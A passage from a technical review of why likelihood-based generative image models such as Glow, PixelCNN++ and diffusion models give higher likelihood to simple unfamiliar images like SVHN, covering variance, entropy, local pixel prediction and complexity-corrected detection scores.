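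In the most informative control, Nalisnick and colleagues separately plotted the two terms of a flow's likelihood, the Gaussian term and the volume term. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN, roughly as Bishop would have expected. The volume term was much higher for SVHN, enough to make the total likelihood higher too.

That made the volume term the most likely cause. To test this, they rebuilt Glow so that its coupling layers could only shift values, not scale them, which makes the volume term the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood. The entire difference now had to come from the Gaussian term, which had previously been higher for the familiar images, so fixing either term alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Their explanation is based on the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values.

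### Diffusion and flow-matching models

Generative models now produce much better images than Glow did, but on this pair of datasets they are no better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Heng and colleagues scored images with the likelihood bound of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.091 against SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.105 with a flow-matching model, in which a network learns a velocity at every point in space that moves random noise along a continuous path to an image. The likelihood comes from adding up how much the space expands or contracts along that path. Serrà and colleagues had earlier measured 0.083 for both Glow and PixelCNN++.

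Bomatter and colleagues also ran a test that changes low-level statistics while keeping the content. CIFAR-10-C is a benchmark that applies 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10's test images, so a dog remains a dog but becomes blurred, noisy or foggy. They scored the damaged images against the originals using the likelihood of the same flow-matching model:

| Damage to the CIFAR-10 images | AUROC of likelihood |
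|---|---|
| Contrast change | 0.19 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 |
| Zoom blur | 0.20 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 |
| Fog | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 |
| Snow | 0.69 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 |

A blurred photograph had a higher likelihood than an undamaged one in about 80% of random pairs. This reversal is nearly as strong as the one on SVHN, and blurring adds no digits or other new objects, so the SVHN reversal doesn't need them either. Adding noise, the opposite kind of change, produces perfect detection. The images the model rated most likely were simple ones with flat backgrounds, some from CIFAR-10 itself.

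The evidence is less direct for rectified flows, which connect noise and images by straight lines and are closely related to Bomatter and colleagues' model. Recent image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use this method. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) ranked held-out CIFAR-10 images by likelihood and showed that simple images, which compress to small files, ranked highest. They illustrated this with example images and did not test SVHN, so their result confirms that simple images receive higher likelihoods but only suggests the reversal between datasets.

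Their main experiment used the model's prediction error to test whether an image had been in the training set. Simple images had low errors whether or not the model had trained on them. Dividing the error by the size of the image's JPEG file raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.751 to 0.849. Such a large gain from a crude correction suggests that simplicity has a substantial effect on the error.

### What an AUROC of 0.091 contains

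The diffusion model's likelihood carries useful information for separating the two datasets. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.909, which is better than the 0.859 from the *CSI* smoothness score and slightly worse than the 0.923 from flagging small PNG files. The flow-matching model also holds information that is missing from its likelihood, since Bomatter and colleagues' detector gets 0.946 from the noise to which the same model maps each image.

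Permanently reversing the sign of the likelihood score would be a mistake, however, because the detector would then rate random pixels, which have very low likelihood, as the most familiar images.

### Swapping the two datasets

Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images, as Bishop's rule requires, and Glow trained on MNIST likewise gives Fashion-MNIST images a lower likelihood than MNIST images. But SVHN images also get the higher likelihood when Glow is trained on CIFAR-10, so the order of the two datasets stays the same whichever one is familiar.

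Training data does have some effect on these likelihoods. A Glow trained on SVHN averages 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN's test images, compared with 2.389 for the Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Training on SVHN therefore lowers the average by about 1,000 bits per image, less than a third of the 3,300 bits by which SVHN images score better than CIFAR-10 images under the CIFAR-10 model.

The AUROCs reported by Bomatter and colleagues allow a similar check on three dataset pairs. If a score ignored its training data, its AUROCs in the two directions would add up to 1, whereas those of a perfect detector would add up to 2.

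| Pair | Trained on the first | Trained on the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.105 | 0.980 | 1.085 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.179 | 0.999 | 1.178 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.496 | 0.728 | 1.224 |

All three sums are much closer to 1 than to 2. They somewhat understate the influence of training, because AUROC has little room to rise once it is near 1. Even so, the 0.980 on SVHN against CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the model has learned what house numbers look like, because a model trained on the wrong dataset would rank the images in nearly the same order.

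### SVHN's easy test images

The size of these effects depends partly on a flaw in SVHN. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that SVHN's training and test images are not random draws from the same source, although researchers normally assume this about a dataset.

Xiao and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through a pretrained classifier and compares the means and covariances of the resulting features. Two random samples of SVHN training images were 3.3 apart, but a training sample and a test sample were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. The SVHN test images appear to be simpler. A diffusion model and a variational autoencoder trained on SVHN both gave the test images higher likelihoods than the training images, even though the models had been trained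 to maximise the likelihood of the training images. This reversal disappeared when Xiao and colleagues pooled all the images and split them again at random. Classifiers perform about the same on the original and the new split, which probably explains why so few people noticed the mismatch.

Nalisnick and colleagues and Bomatter and colleagues both used the official test images, so their reversals are probably somewhat exaggerated. The flaw also inflates the scores of models trained on SVHN, because their familiar test images are unusually easy. But it can't explain the reversal itself. Heng and colleagues compared the training images of both datasets and still got 0.091, even though the model was trained on the CIFAR-10 images, which should have given them an advantage. The reversal between Fashion-MNIST and MNIST also doesn't involve SVHN.

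### Why tables of numbers rarely show the effect

Morningstar and colleagues suspect that Bishop's early success was a coincidence, or that it depended on having only 16 numbers per input. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, offer some support for the second idea. They trained a simple flow on each of 47 tabular datasets, where every example is a row of measurements, and used its likelihood to find the anomalies. The AUROC fell below 0.5 only on a yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. The flow's average AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of the 14 detectors compared.

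Kim and colleagues count a low AUROC as counterintuitive only if most other detectors do clearly better on the same data, and none of the 47 datasets meets that definition. On yeast, eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5. The definition is rather lenient, but the count of one score below 0.5 in 47 datasets doesn't depend on it.

Kim and colleagues propose two reasons. One is that the columns of a table are less correlated than the pixels of an image. A flow can predict most pixels well from their neighbours, whatever the image shows. The researchers compare each dataset's intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the data vary in, with its number of columns or pixel values. For CIFAR-10, the intrinsic dimension is about 11 out of 3,072, or 0.4%. For the four tabular datasets they list as examples, it is between 39% and 81% of the number of columns.

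The other reason is that tables have fewer dimensions, usually under 100. Let $P$ be the familiar distribution, $Q$ the unfamiliar one and $p_\theta$ the model. The average advantage of familiar data in log-likelihood is then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable a distribution is, and the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how badly the model fits it. A well-trained model fits $P$ closely, so the divergence for $P$ is near zero. The advantage then becomes negative when the entropy of the familiar data exceeds that of the unfamiliar data by more than the divergence for the unfamiliar data.

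Such a disadvantage lowers the AUROC more when there are more dimensions. Suppose the features are independent and each favours the unfamiliar example by a twentieth of a standard deviation. The total disadvantage grows with the number of features, but the random variation grows only with its square root. The AUROC would be about 0.41 with 20 features and about 0.003 with 3,072. This exaggerates the effect for images, because their pixels are far from independent.

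Kim and colleagues tested the idea by reducing images to a smaller number of nearly independent components before training a flow on them:

| In-distribution | OOD | 1,024 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |

Using fewer components moved every AUROC towards 0.5, including the good one in the last row, but raised none of the reversed pairs above 0.5. Low dimension can therefore explain why a reversal in tabular data would be mild, but not why likelihood usually ranks the anomalies correctly. The kind of anomaly probably matters too. Fraudulent payments and faulty readings are presumably more likely to have extreme or scattered values than to be unusually regular, and in that case the entropy terms favour the familiar data from the start.

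## Why smooth images receive high likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the reversal to the small variance of SVHN's pixel values, which have about the same average as CIFAR-10's but stay closer to it. A model whose density peaks near that average would assign higher likelihood to SVHN images, regardless of what they show.

Later experiments suggest that variance is at most a small part of the explanation. How well a model can predict each pixel from its neighbours seems to matter much more, and this prediction is easy in smooth images. Nobody has fully explained why so many different models assign high likelihood to smooth images.

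### Variance around a shared mean

The variance argument is easiest to follow with a single number in place of an image. Suppose the training data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the model fits them perfectly. The model's log-density at $x$ is then a constant minus $x^2/8$. The term $x^2/8$ averages 0.5 over the training data but only 0.125 over new data with mean 0 and variance 1, so the new data have higher log-density on average despite the perfect fit.

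For images, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the model's log-density by a quadratic around a point $x_0$:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^{\top}(x-x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^{\top}H(x-x_0)$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the log-density at $x_0$, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-density curves. They averaged this expression over the OOD images (distribution $q$) and over the training images ($p^*$), then subtracted one average from the other. The constant cancels. If both datasets have $x_0$ as their mean, the slope term averages to zero, which leaves

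$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\left[H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right],$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices and the trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The means of SVHN and CIFAR-10 are not exactly equal, but they differ by less than 38 of the 256 brightness levels at every pixel position.

In a flow, both the Gaussian term and the volume term contribute to $H$. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore applied the formula to constant-volume Glow, the version whose coupling layers can only shift values, so that the volume term drops out. They also treated the covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores all correlations between pixels. The difference in average log-likelihood between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is then approximately

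$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\left(V_c^{\text{SVHN}} - V_c^{\text{CIFAR}}\right).$$

In this expression $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian to which the flow maps images, and $\alpha_c$ depends on the weights with which the flow mixes the colour channels. $V_c$ is the variance of channel $c$, apparently added up over all 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The three channels have variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, or roughly 0.05 and 0.06 per pixel value. Inserting them gives

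$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right] \geq 0.$$

Training can change each $\alpha_c$, but its square is never negative, so the formula always predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN. That would explain why neither early stopping nor averaging five models removed the reversal. Replacing the Gaussian with another distribution whose log-density curves downwards, such as a logistic, would not change the sign of the predicted difference either.

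Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the idea by moving all pixel values towards middle grey, which shrinks their variance. This raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The idea also fits their results for Glow trained on ImageNet, which has the highest variance of the datasets they compared. SVHN, with the lowest variance, had the highest likelihood under that model.

However, the derivation does not cover ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies from image to image. It also treats the shift that each coupling layer applies to half of its values as a constant, although in Glow a network calculates this shift from the other half. Without that network, neighbouring pixels do not affect each other, and the formula does not account for smoothness. Randomly shuffling the pixels of every image would hardly change the formula's prediction, but a shuffled photograph looks like noise,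 to which Glow assigns very low likelihood.

Smaller pixel variance does not always lead to higher likelihood. Just and Ghosal fitted a Gaussian to CIFAR-10, and its log-density is exactly quadratic, so the trace formula holds without approximation. This Gaussian gave SVHN a much lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, even though SVHN has the smaller pixel variance, because it includes the correlations that the diagonal version leaves out.

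### A little noise reverses the ranking

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the variance account by adding slight Gaussian noise to SVHN's test images. The noise raised the variance of SVHN's pixels only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Yet Glow trained on CIFAR-10 now gave the SVHN images lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images. If variance were the cause, the likelihoods should hardly have changed.

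The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but that much noise would have raised the pixel variance to about 0.057. The reported rise of 0.00004 implies a noise standard deviation of about 0.0064, so 0.0064 is probably the standard deviation, not the variance. Noise with that standard deviation typically changes a pixel by less than two brightness levels out of 256, which most people would not notice.

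Kim and Yoon (2026) ran a similar test in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. They added noise with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.02 to SVHN images and scored the images with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. AUROC was low for the weakest noise, rose steadily with noise strength, and came close to 1 above a standard deviation of about 0.01. This also supports reading Lu and colleagues' 0.0064 as a standard deviation.

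Lu and colleagues conclude that a quadratic approximation is far too coarse for real data. Their test clearly rules out the version based on variance alone, but the general trace formula could still allow the reversal. Independent noise of variance $s^2$ adds $s^2$ to every diagonal entry of $\Sigma_q$, which changes the predicted difference by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\text{Tr}(H).$$

This change can be large even when $s^2$ is tiny, if the log-density falls steeply in many directions. A model of photographs has many such directions because neighbouring pixels in photographs rarely differ irregularly.

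### Entropy and rare, simple images

The noise barely changes the variance, but it makes the pixels much harder to predict, which raises their entropy. In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) proposed entropy as the cause of the paradox, using the formula that Kim and colleagues later applied to tabular data. A dataset with low entropy can have a high average likelihood even if the model fits it rather badly.

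Entropy can rise sharply while pixel variance barely changes. Suppose SVHN images vary along some fine pattern with a standard deviation of 0.001. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 makes the variance along that pattern about 42 times as large. If the values are Gaussian, this adds 2.7 bits of entropy. Across a thousand such patterns, the noise would add 2,700 bits, close to the 3,300-bit advantage in log-likelihood that SVHN images had, while the variance of a typical pixel would hardly change.

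Because images of house numbers have low entropy, a model can generate them extremely rarely and still give them a high density. For example, a model could combine two Glows, drawing 99.9% of its images from one trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% from one trained on SVHN. The SVHN Glow encodes an SVHN image in about 6,320 bits, and the rarity of house numbers in the combined model adds at most 10 bits. A CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 10,640 bits. The combined model therefore gives the SVHN image a much higher likelihood, even though only one in a thousand of its samples would be a house number. The photograph would have the higher likelihood only if the share of house numbers fell below about $10^{-1300}$.

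Training on CIFAR-10 does little to push the total probability a model assigns to house numbers below 0.1%, because reserving that much for them lowers each photograph's log-likelihood by only 0.0014 bits.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) describes the same situation in terms of volume. Simple images have low intrinsic dimension, so they can lie in a region with very high density but too little volume to hold much probability. This would explain why generative models assign high likelihood to such images but do not generate them.

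Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge an objection to the entropy account. If a house number could never occur among CIFAR-10's photographs, a perfect model would give it zero density, and the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ would be infinite, however low the entropy. Real models give house numbers high densities, so an imperfect fit is probably part of the explanation. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also could not reliably measure the entropy of image datasets, which is very difficult in high dimensions, so they could not compare its effect with that of the divergence.

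The entropy account makes the reversal less surprising, but it does not explain how a network trained only on photographs of animals and vehicles can encode house numbers so efficiently.

### How a coupling layer predicts hidden pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the answer inside the coupling layers of RealNVP and Glow. In each layer, a network that receives only the unchanged pixels, $x_{\text{id}}$, calculates a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$ for the others, $x_{\text{change}}$, which are hidden from it:

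$$y_{\text{change}} = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right)\odot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. The layer adds the sum of its log-scales, $\sum_j s_j(x_{\text{id}})$, to the volume term, so larger scales raise the likelihood through this term. But they also push the output away from zero, where the Gaussian density is highest. Large scales therefore raise the likelihood overall only if the shift first cancels most of each hidden pixel, so $-t$ has to be a good prediction of $x_{\text{change}}$.

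Suppose a hidden pixel has the value 0.50 and the network predicts 0.49 from its neighbours. Subtracting the prediction leaves an error of 0.01. Multiplying this by 100 gives 1, an ordinary value for a standard Gaussian, and the scaling adds $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits to the log-likelihood. If the error were 0.1, multiplying by 10 would give the same value but add only 3.3 bits. The network also has to set the scale without knowing the error. With a scale of 100 and an error of 0.1, the output would be 10, and the Gaussian term would be about 70 bits lower than at 1.

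Smooth images are easy to predict from neighbouring pixels. RealNVP's usual mask is a checkerboard, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours on all sides, and in a patch of uniform colour their average is nearly always right. Glow and the later layers of RealNVP hide whole channels, but they first rearrange the image so that neighbouring pixels end up in different channels, and the network still predicts each pixel from those beside it. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the scales and found the largest ones in backgrounds and other areas of uniform colour.

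This mechanism would also explain the noise test. In a flat patch where the network predicts errors of about 0.002, it would multiply them by about 500. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 would then lower the Gaussian term by about 7 bits per pixel value, unless the network detected the noise in the neighbouring pixels and reduced the scale. SVHN's original advantage was about 1.1 bits per pixel value, so even a much weaker effect would cancel it.

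None of this requires the network to learn what the training images show. A small RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although its training data contained no digits. Another trained on ImageNet did the same for CelebA faces.

### Information passed between layers

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether neighbouring pixels alone explained the high likelihoods by training a three-layer RealNVP on Fashion-MNIST with a different mask. The first layer changed the bottom half of the image using the top half, the second changed the top half using the bottom, and the third changed the bottom again. With this mask, most hidden pixels had no visible neighbours.

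The first layer predicted its half poorly, as expected. The other two layers reproduced their halves almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits. A network that has only seen clothing cannot work out the top of a 7 from the bottom, so Kirichenko and colleagues propose that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half while changing it, and the next layer decodes it. They call this co-adaptation and suspect that it also happens with the usual masks.

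They then tried to block both routes. One change was a mask that works through the image a quarter at a time, so information from one quarter has to pass through several layers before it can help predict that quarter. Another was a bottleneck, which forces the network inside each coupling layer to pass its input through a small number of values. If the bottleneck is narrow enough, the network cannot copy all the fine detail, so it has to rely more on patterns common in the training data.

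Both changes helped separate Fashion-MNIST from MNIST. With the quarter-by-quarter mask, the clothing images had a higher likelihood on average than the digits. With bottlenecks of 50 or 10 values, the likelihood of the clothing images stayed about the same, while that of the digits fell well below it. In the middle layers of the narrowest network, the predictions for a digit began to look like clothing.

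The results for CelebA were less convincing. Both changes narrowed its likelihood gap with SVHN, but SVHN's likelihood was still slightly higher. Either local prediction is only part of the cause, or these changes did not remove enough of it.

Flows can separate these datasets when trained to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and it clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN. But the effect did not carry over to other unfamiliar images. A flow trained to give CelebA a low likelihood still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

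Ordinary training does not push a model to give low likelihood to images outside the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of other images, there is a second density that gives every training image the same likelihood as the first does and also gives the other images high likelihood. Since both fit the training data equally well, the network's design and how it is trained determine which one it learns.

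The model does learn something about content. Kirichenko and colleagues took a RealNVP trained on CelebA, mapped SVHN and CIFAR-10 images to the Gaussian, replaced the values corresponding to a square in the middle with random ones, and mapped the result back. The model filled the square with a face and partly matched it to the background. But what it learned about faces contributes too little to the likelihood to outweigh all the easily predicted pixels.

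### Models trained on different images give similar rankings

If local prediction dominates the likelihood, models trained on different datasets should rank images in almost the same order. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small web images from which the CIFAR datasets were taken. The Spearman correlation between rankings was above 0.96 for every pair of models, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

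They then looked for simpler scores that would reproduce the ranking:

| Score compared with Glow's likelihood | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Glow trained on a different dataset | above 0.96 |
| Small Glow that scores 8-by-8 patches separately | above 0.95 |
| How common each pixel's difference from its neighbours is | above 0.83 |

The score in the last row needs no neural network. It takes the difference between each pixel and the average of the 3-by-3 block around it, looks up how common that difference is, and adds up the logarithms of these frequencies over the image. The patch model cannot represent anything larger than a quarter of the image's width, yet its ranking is nearly the same as a full Glow's.

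Training on the same dataset used for evaluation makes surprisingly little difference. On CIFAR-10, the Glow trained on Tiny Images averaged 3.41 bits per dimension, and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 itself averaged 3.40, a gain of about 30 bits per image. Removing the CIFAR images from Tiny Images did not substantially change the result. The gain was larger for SVHN, where training on SVHN itself lowered the average from 2.34 to 2.07 bits per dimension, or by about 830 bits per image.

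*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reports that an autoregressive model predicting each pixel only from nearby pixels gave better likelihoods on unfamiliar datasets than one that could use the whole preceding image. Long-range patterns are more specific to the training data than local patterns, which carry over from one dataset to another.

### Mixing the amplitude of one image with the phase of another

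These correlations could still arise if content and smoothness usually went together. Schirrmeister and colleagues separated them with a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is its position. An image with strong fine waves has a lot of fine detail, so the amplitudes show how smooth an image is. The phases determine where the waves line up to form edges, so they carry most of the recognisable shapes.

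One experiment combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another and turned the result back into pixels. A person looking at the mixed image mostly sees the objects from the image that supplied the phases. But the likelihoods of the mixed images under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had a rank correlation above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the phases.

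This experiment is probably the clearest evidence that Glow's likelihood depends little on content, because the visible objects change while the strength of fine and coarse detail stays the same. However, the mixed images look unnatural, so the exact correlations may not apply to ordinary photographs.

### A worse model that detects better

Schirrmeister and colleagues suspected that convolutions were partly responsible. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it learns local patterns easily. They built a Glow with fully connected layers instead, in which every pixel value can affect every other from the start, and trained both kinds on Fashion-MNIST:

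| Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST | Bits per dimension | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Fully connected | 4.8 | 0.81 |

The fully connected model needs about 1,500 more bits than the convolutional model to encode each image of clothing, but it is much better at telling clothing from digits. Its ranking of images by likelihood also depends on the training data. The rankings from fully connected models trained on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST had a correlation of −0.2, compared with 0.85 for convolutional models.

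The comparison is imperfect because the fully connected model also had a quarter as many layers, and some of its weights stayed at their random starting values. It also covers only one pair of simple greyscale datasets. Still, it shows that a better likelihood on the training data does not guarantee better detection. Much of the convolutional model's likelihood advantage probably comes from predicting neighbouring pixels, which it can do equally well for digits.

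### Other explanations for flows

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, object that PixelCNN shows the same reversal without coupling layers, so the design of flows cannot be the only cause. The objection is fair against a narrow reading of Kirichenko and colleagues, but PixelCNN also predicts each pixel from nearby pixels, so smooth areas should raise its likelihood for much the same reason.

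Osada and colleagues hypothesise that flows map simple images closer to the centre of the Gaussian, where its density is highest. To test this, they averaged the pixels of random-noise images in blocks of increasing size, producing images without objects that ranged from fine speckle to a single flat colour. They also made CIFAR-10 photographs coarser or noisier. In five kinds of flow trained on CIFAR-10, the simpler versions had higher densities after mapping. In the three with a variable volume term, that term was also higher for the simpler versions.

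SVHN does not fully fit this pattern. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 maps SVHN images to about the same distance from the centre as CIFAR-10 images, even though SVHN images are simpler. Osada and colleagues suggest that the flow would place unfamiliar images further out, but that SVHN's simplicity happens to move them back by the same amount. This is possible but hard to test, because nobody can observe where the flow would place SVHN images without the effect of their simplicity. The inequality they use to connect complexity and density is also more a description of the effect than an explanation, because it rests partly on the observed pattern.

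For Glow, the volume term seems to matter more than the Gaussian term. Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by total likelihood and by each term alone. The total-likelihood ranking had a correlation of 0.9975 with the volume-term ranking and 0.588 with the Gaussian-term ranking.

### Rankings from simple to complex

The pattern also appears within a single dataset. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images with the highest likelihood under diffusion models. The search found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Images with higher densities also tended to compress to smaller files.

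Lu and colleagues compared six models on CIFAR-10's test images. Four provide likelihoods: Glow, PixelCNN++, a diffusion model, and iGPT, which predicts pixels one after another with the same kind of network as a language model. The other two, I-JEPA and DINOv2, turn images into features for other tasks and have no likelihood. For these, they built a substitute by measuring how strongly the features respond to small changes in the pixels, much like the volume term of a flow.

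Five of the six models ranked the images from simple to complex, with pictures that had plain backgrounds and large uniform areas first and cluttered, heavily textured ones last. The rank correlation between the diffusion model and PixelCNN++ was 0.89. Ranking the images by JPEG file size, smallest first, gave correlations of 0.90 with PixelCNN++, 0.76 with the diffusion model, 0.73 with iGPT and 0.58 with I-JEPA.

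DINOv2 was the exception, with a ranking almost unrelated to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT (correlations between −0.07 and −0.02). Lu and colleagues suspect this is because they had to enlarge CIFAR-10's small images considerably to suit DINOv2. But they also enlarged the images for I-JEPA and the diffusion model, so enlargement alone cannot be the reason. DINOv2 did agree with those two models on full-size ImageNet photographs of eagles, with correlations of about 0.54 to 0.57.

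Next, Lu and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the ranking from simple images in the training data. They retrained three of the models on only the least likely 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, which are also the most complex, and then on only the least likely image, which was the same for all three. The table gives the correlation of each new ranking with the ranking from full training. Entries with two figures show results from two stages of training.

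| Training data | Glow | iGPT | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complex 10% | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| One complex image | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| None | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Glow and iGPT still assigned the highest likelihood to simple images after training on one complex image. One image may be enough to produce this ranking if the models mainly learn local prediction, because even a cluttered photograph contains about a thousand examples of how a pixel relates to its neighbours. PixelCNN++ lost this ranking when trained on one image. It seemed to rank images by how closely they resembled the training image, probably because it had memorised that image's colours and textures.

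Before training, iGPT and PixelCNN++ don't favor simple images, whereas Glow already favors them moderately. The variance account may be partly right for Glow. With the usual starting weights, Glow's coupling layers do almost nothing, so an untrained Glow would mainly give high likelihoods to images whose pixel values stay close to the average.

Local prediction explains fairly well why flows and autoregressive models give smooth images high likelihood. It may also explain this for diffusion models, since noise should be easier to remove from a smooth image. It is much less clear why I-JEPA ranks images in a similar order, because it is trained to predict the features of hidden regions and never their pixels. Lu and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem.

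## Correcting likelihood for image complexity

Models give simple images high likelihood, and it might be possible to correct for this without fully explaining it, by measuring how simple each image is. Serrà and colleagues proposed subtracting an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950.

Other researchers have confirmed a large gain on SVHN, though the gain is smaller with PNG as the compressor. They found that the same subtraction can make a detector fail on dataset pairs where plain likelihood works well.

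### From random pixels to flat colour

Serrà and colleagues tested the effect of complexity by averaging noise over blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. At 32, the image is a single flat colour. The likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily with block width, and PixelCNN++ gave similar results. Osada and colleagues later used block-averaged noise too.

They attribute the rise to complexity because only the block width changed. But averaging also reduces the variance of the pixel values. The standard deviation is about 74 brightness levels for random pixel values, 37 for averages over 2-by-2 blocks, and about 2 for averages over the whole image. The images therefore get closer to middle grey as they get simpler, and the variance account of Nalisnick and colleagues predicts the same rise in likelihood. The slight noise that Lu and colleagues added to SVHN separates the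 two explanations better because it barely changed the variance.

### Why compressed size bounds complexity from above

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an image $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A flat grey image has a very short program, which repeats one colour 1,024 times. For most images of random pixels, no program is much shorter than a list of all the pixel values.

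No algorithm can compute $K(x)$ for every image, but any lossless compressor gives an upper bound. Suppose the compressor $C$ turns the image into a file of $|C(x)|$ bits, and the program that decompresses such files is $d$ bits long. The decompressor and the file together form a program that outputs the image. The shortest program cannot be longer than this one, so

$$K(x) \leq |C(x)| + d.$$

The constant $d$ is the same for every image, so it cancels when we compare two images. For a tiny CIFAR-10 image, $d$ may well be larger than the image, so the bound is more useful for ranking images than for estimating the complexity of any single image.

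The bound can also be much looser for some images than for others. For example, a short program can generate pseudorandom pixels, but the PNG file is large because PNG compression cannot recover that program. PNG also does not use the symmetry of a face to reduce file size. Compressed size therefore depends on which regularities a compressor can exploit.

Serrà and colleagues tried PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, the most recent of the three formats. They also used whichever compressor gave the smallest file for each image, which tightens the bound. This made no clear difference, because FLIF nearly always gave the smallest file.

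Across all the datasets, likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated with compressed size at between −0.90 and −0.96. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, the correlation was between −0.75 and −0.78. These are Pearson correlations, which a few extreme groups can make very strong. The datasets included flat colours and random pixels, so the correlation among ordinary photographs may be weaker.

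### The score as a likelihood ratio

The corrected score is the difference between two quantities in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x)$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood under the trained model, and $L(x) = |C(x)|/D$ is the compressed size. A higher $S$ indicates a less familiar image.

Serrà and colleagues derive the score by treating the compressor as a second probability model. An efficient code gives short files to probable images, so one can read a file length backwards as a probability:

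$$p_0(x) = 2^{-|C(x)|}$$

If no compressed file is the beginning of another, these values add up to at most 1 over all possible images, a result known as the Kraft inequality. They can therefore serve as probabilities. Let $M$ be the trained model and $M_0$ the compressor. Bayes' rule gives the relative probability that the image came from each:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(M_0 \mid x)}{P(M \mid x)} = \log_2 \frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)} + \log_2 \frac{P(M_0)}{P(M)}$$

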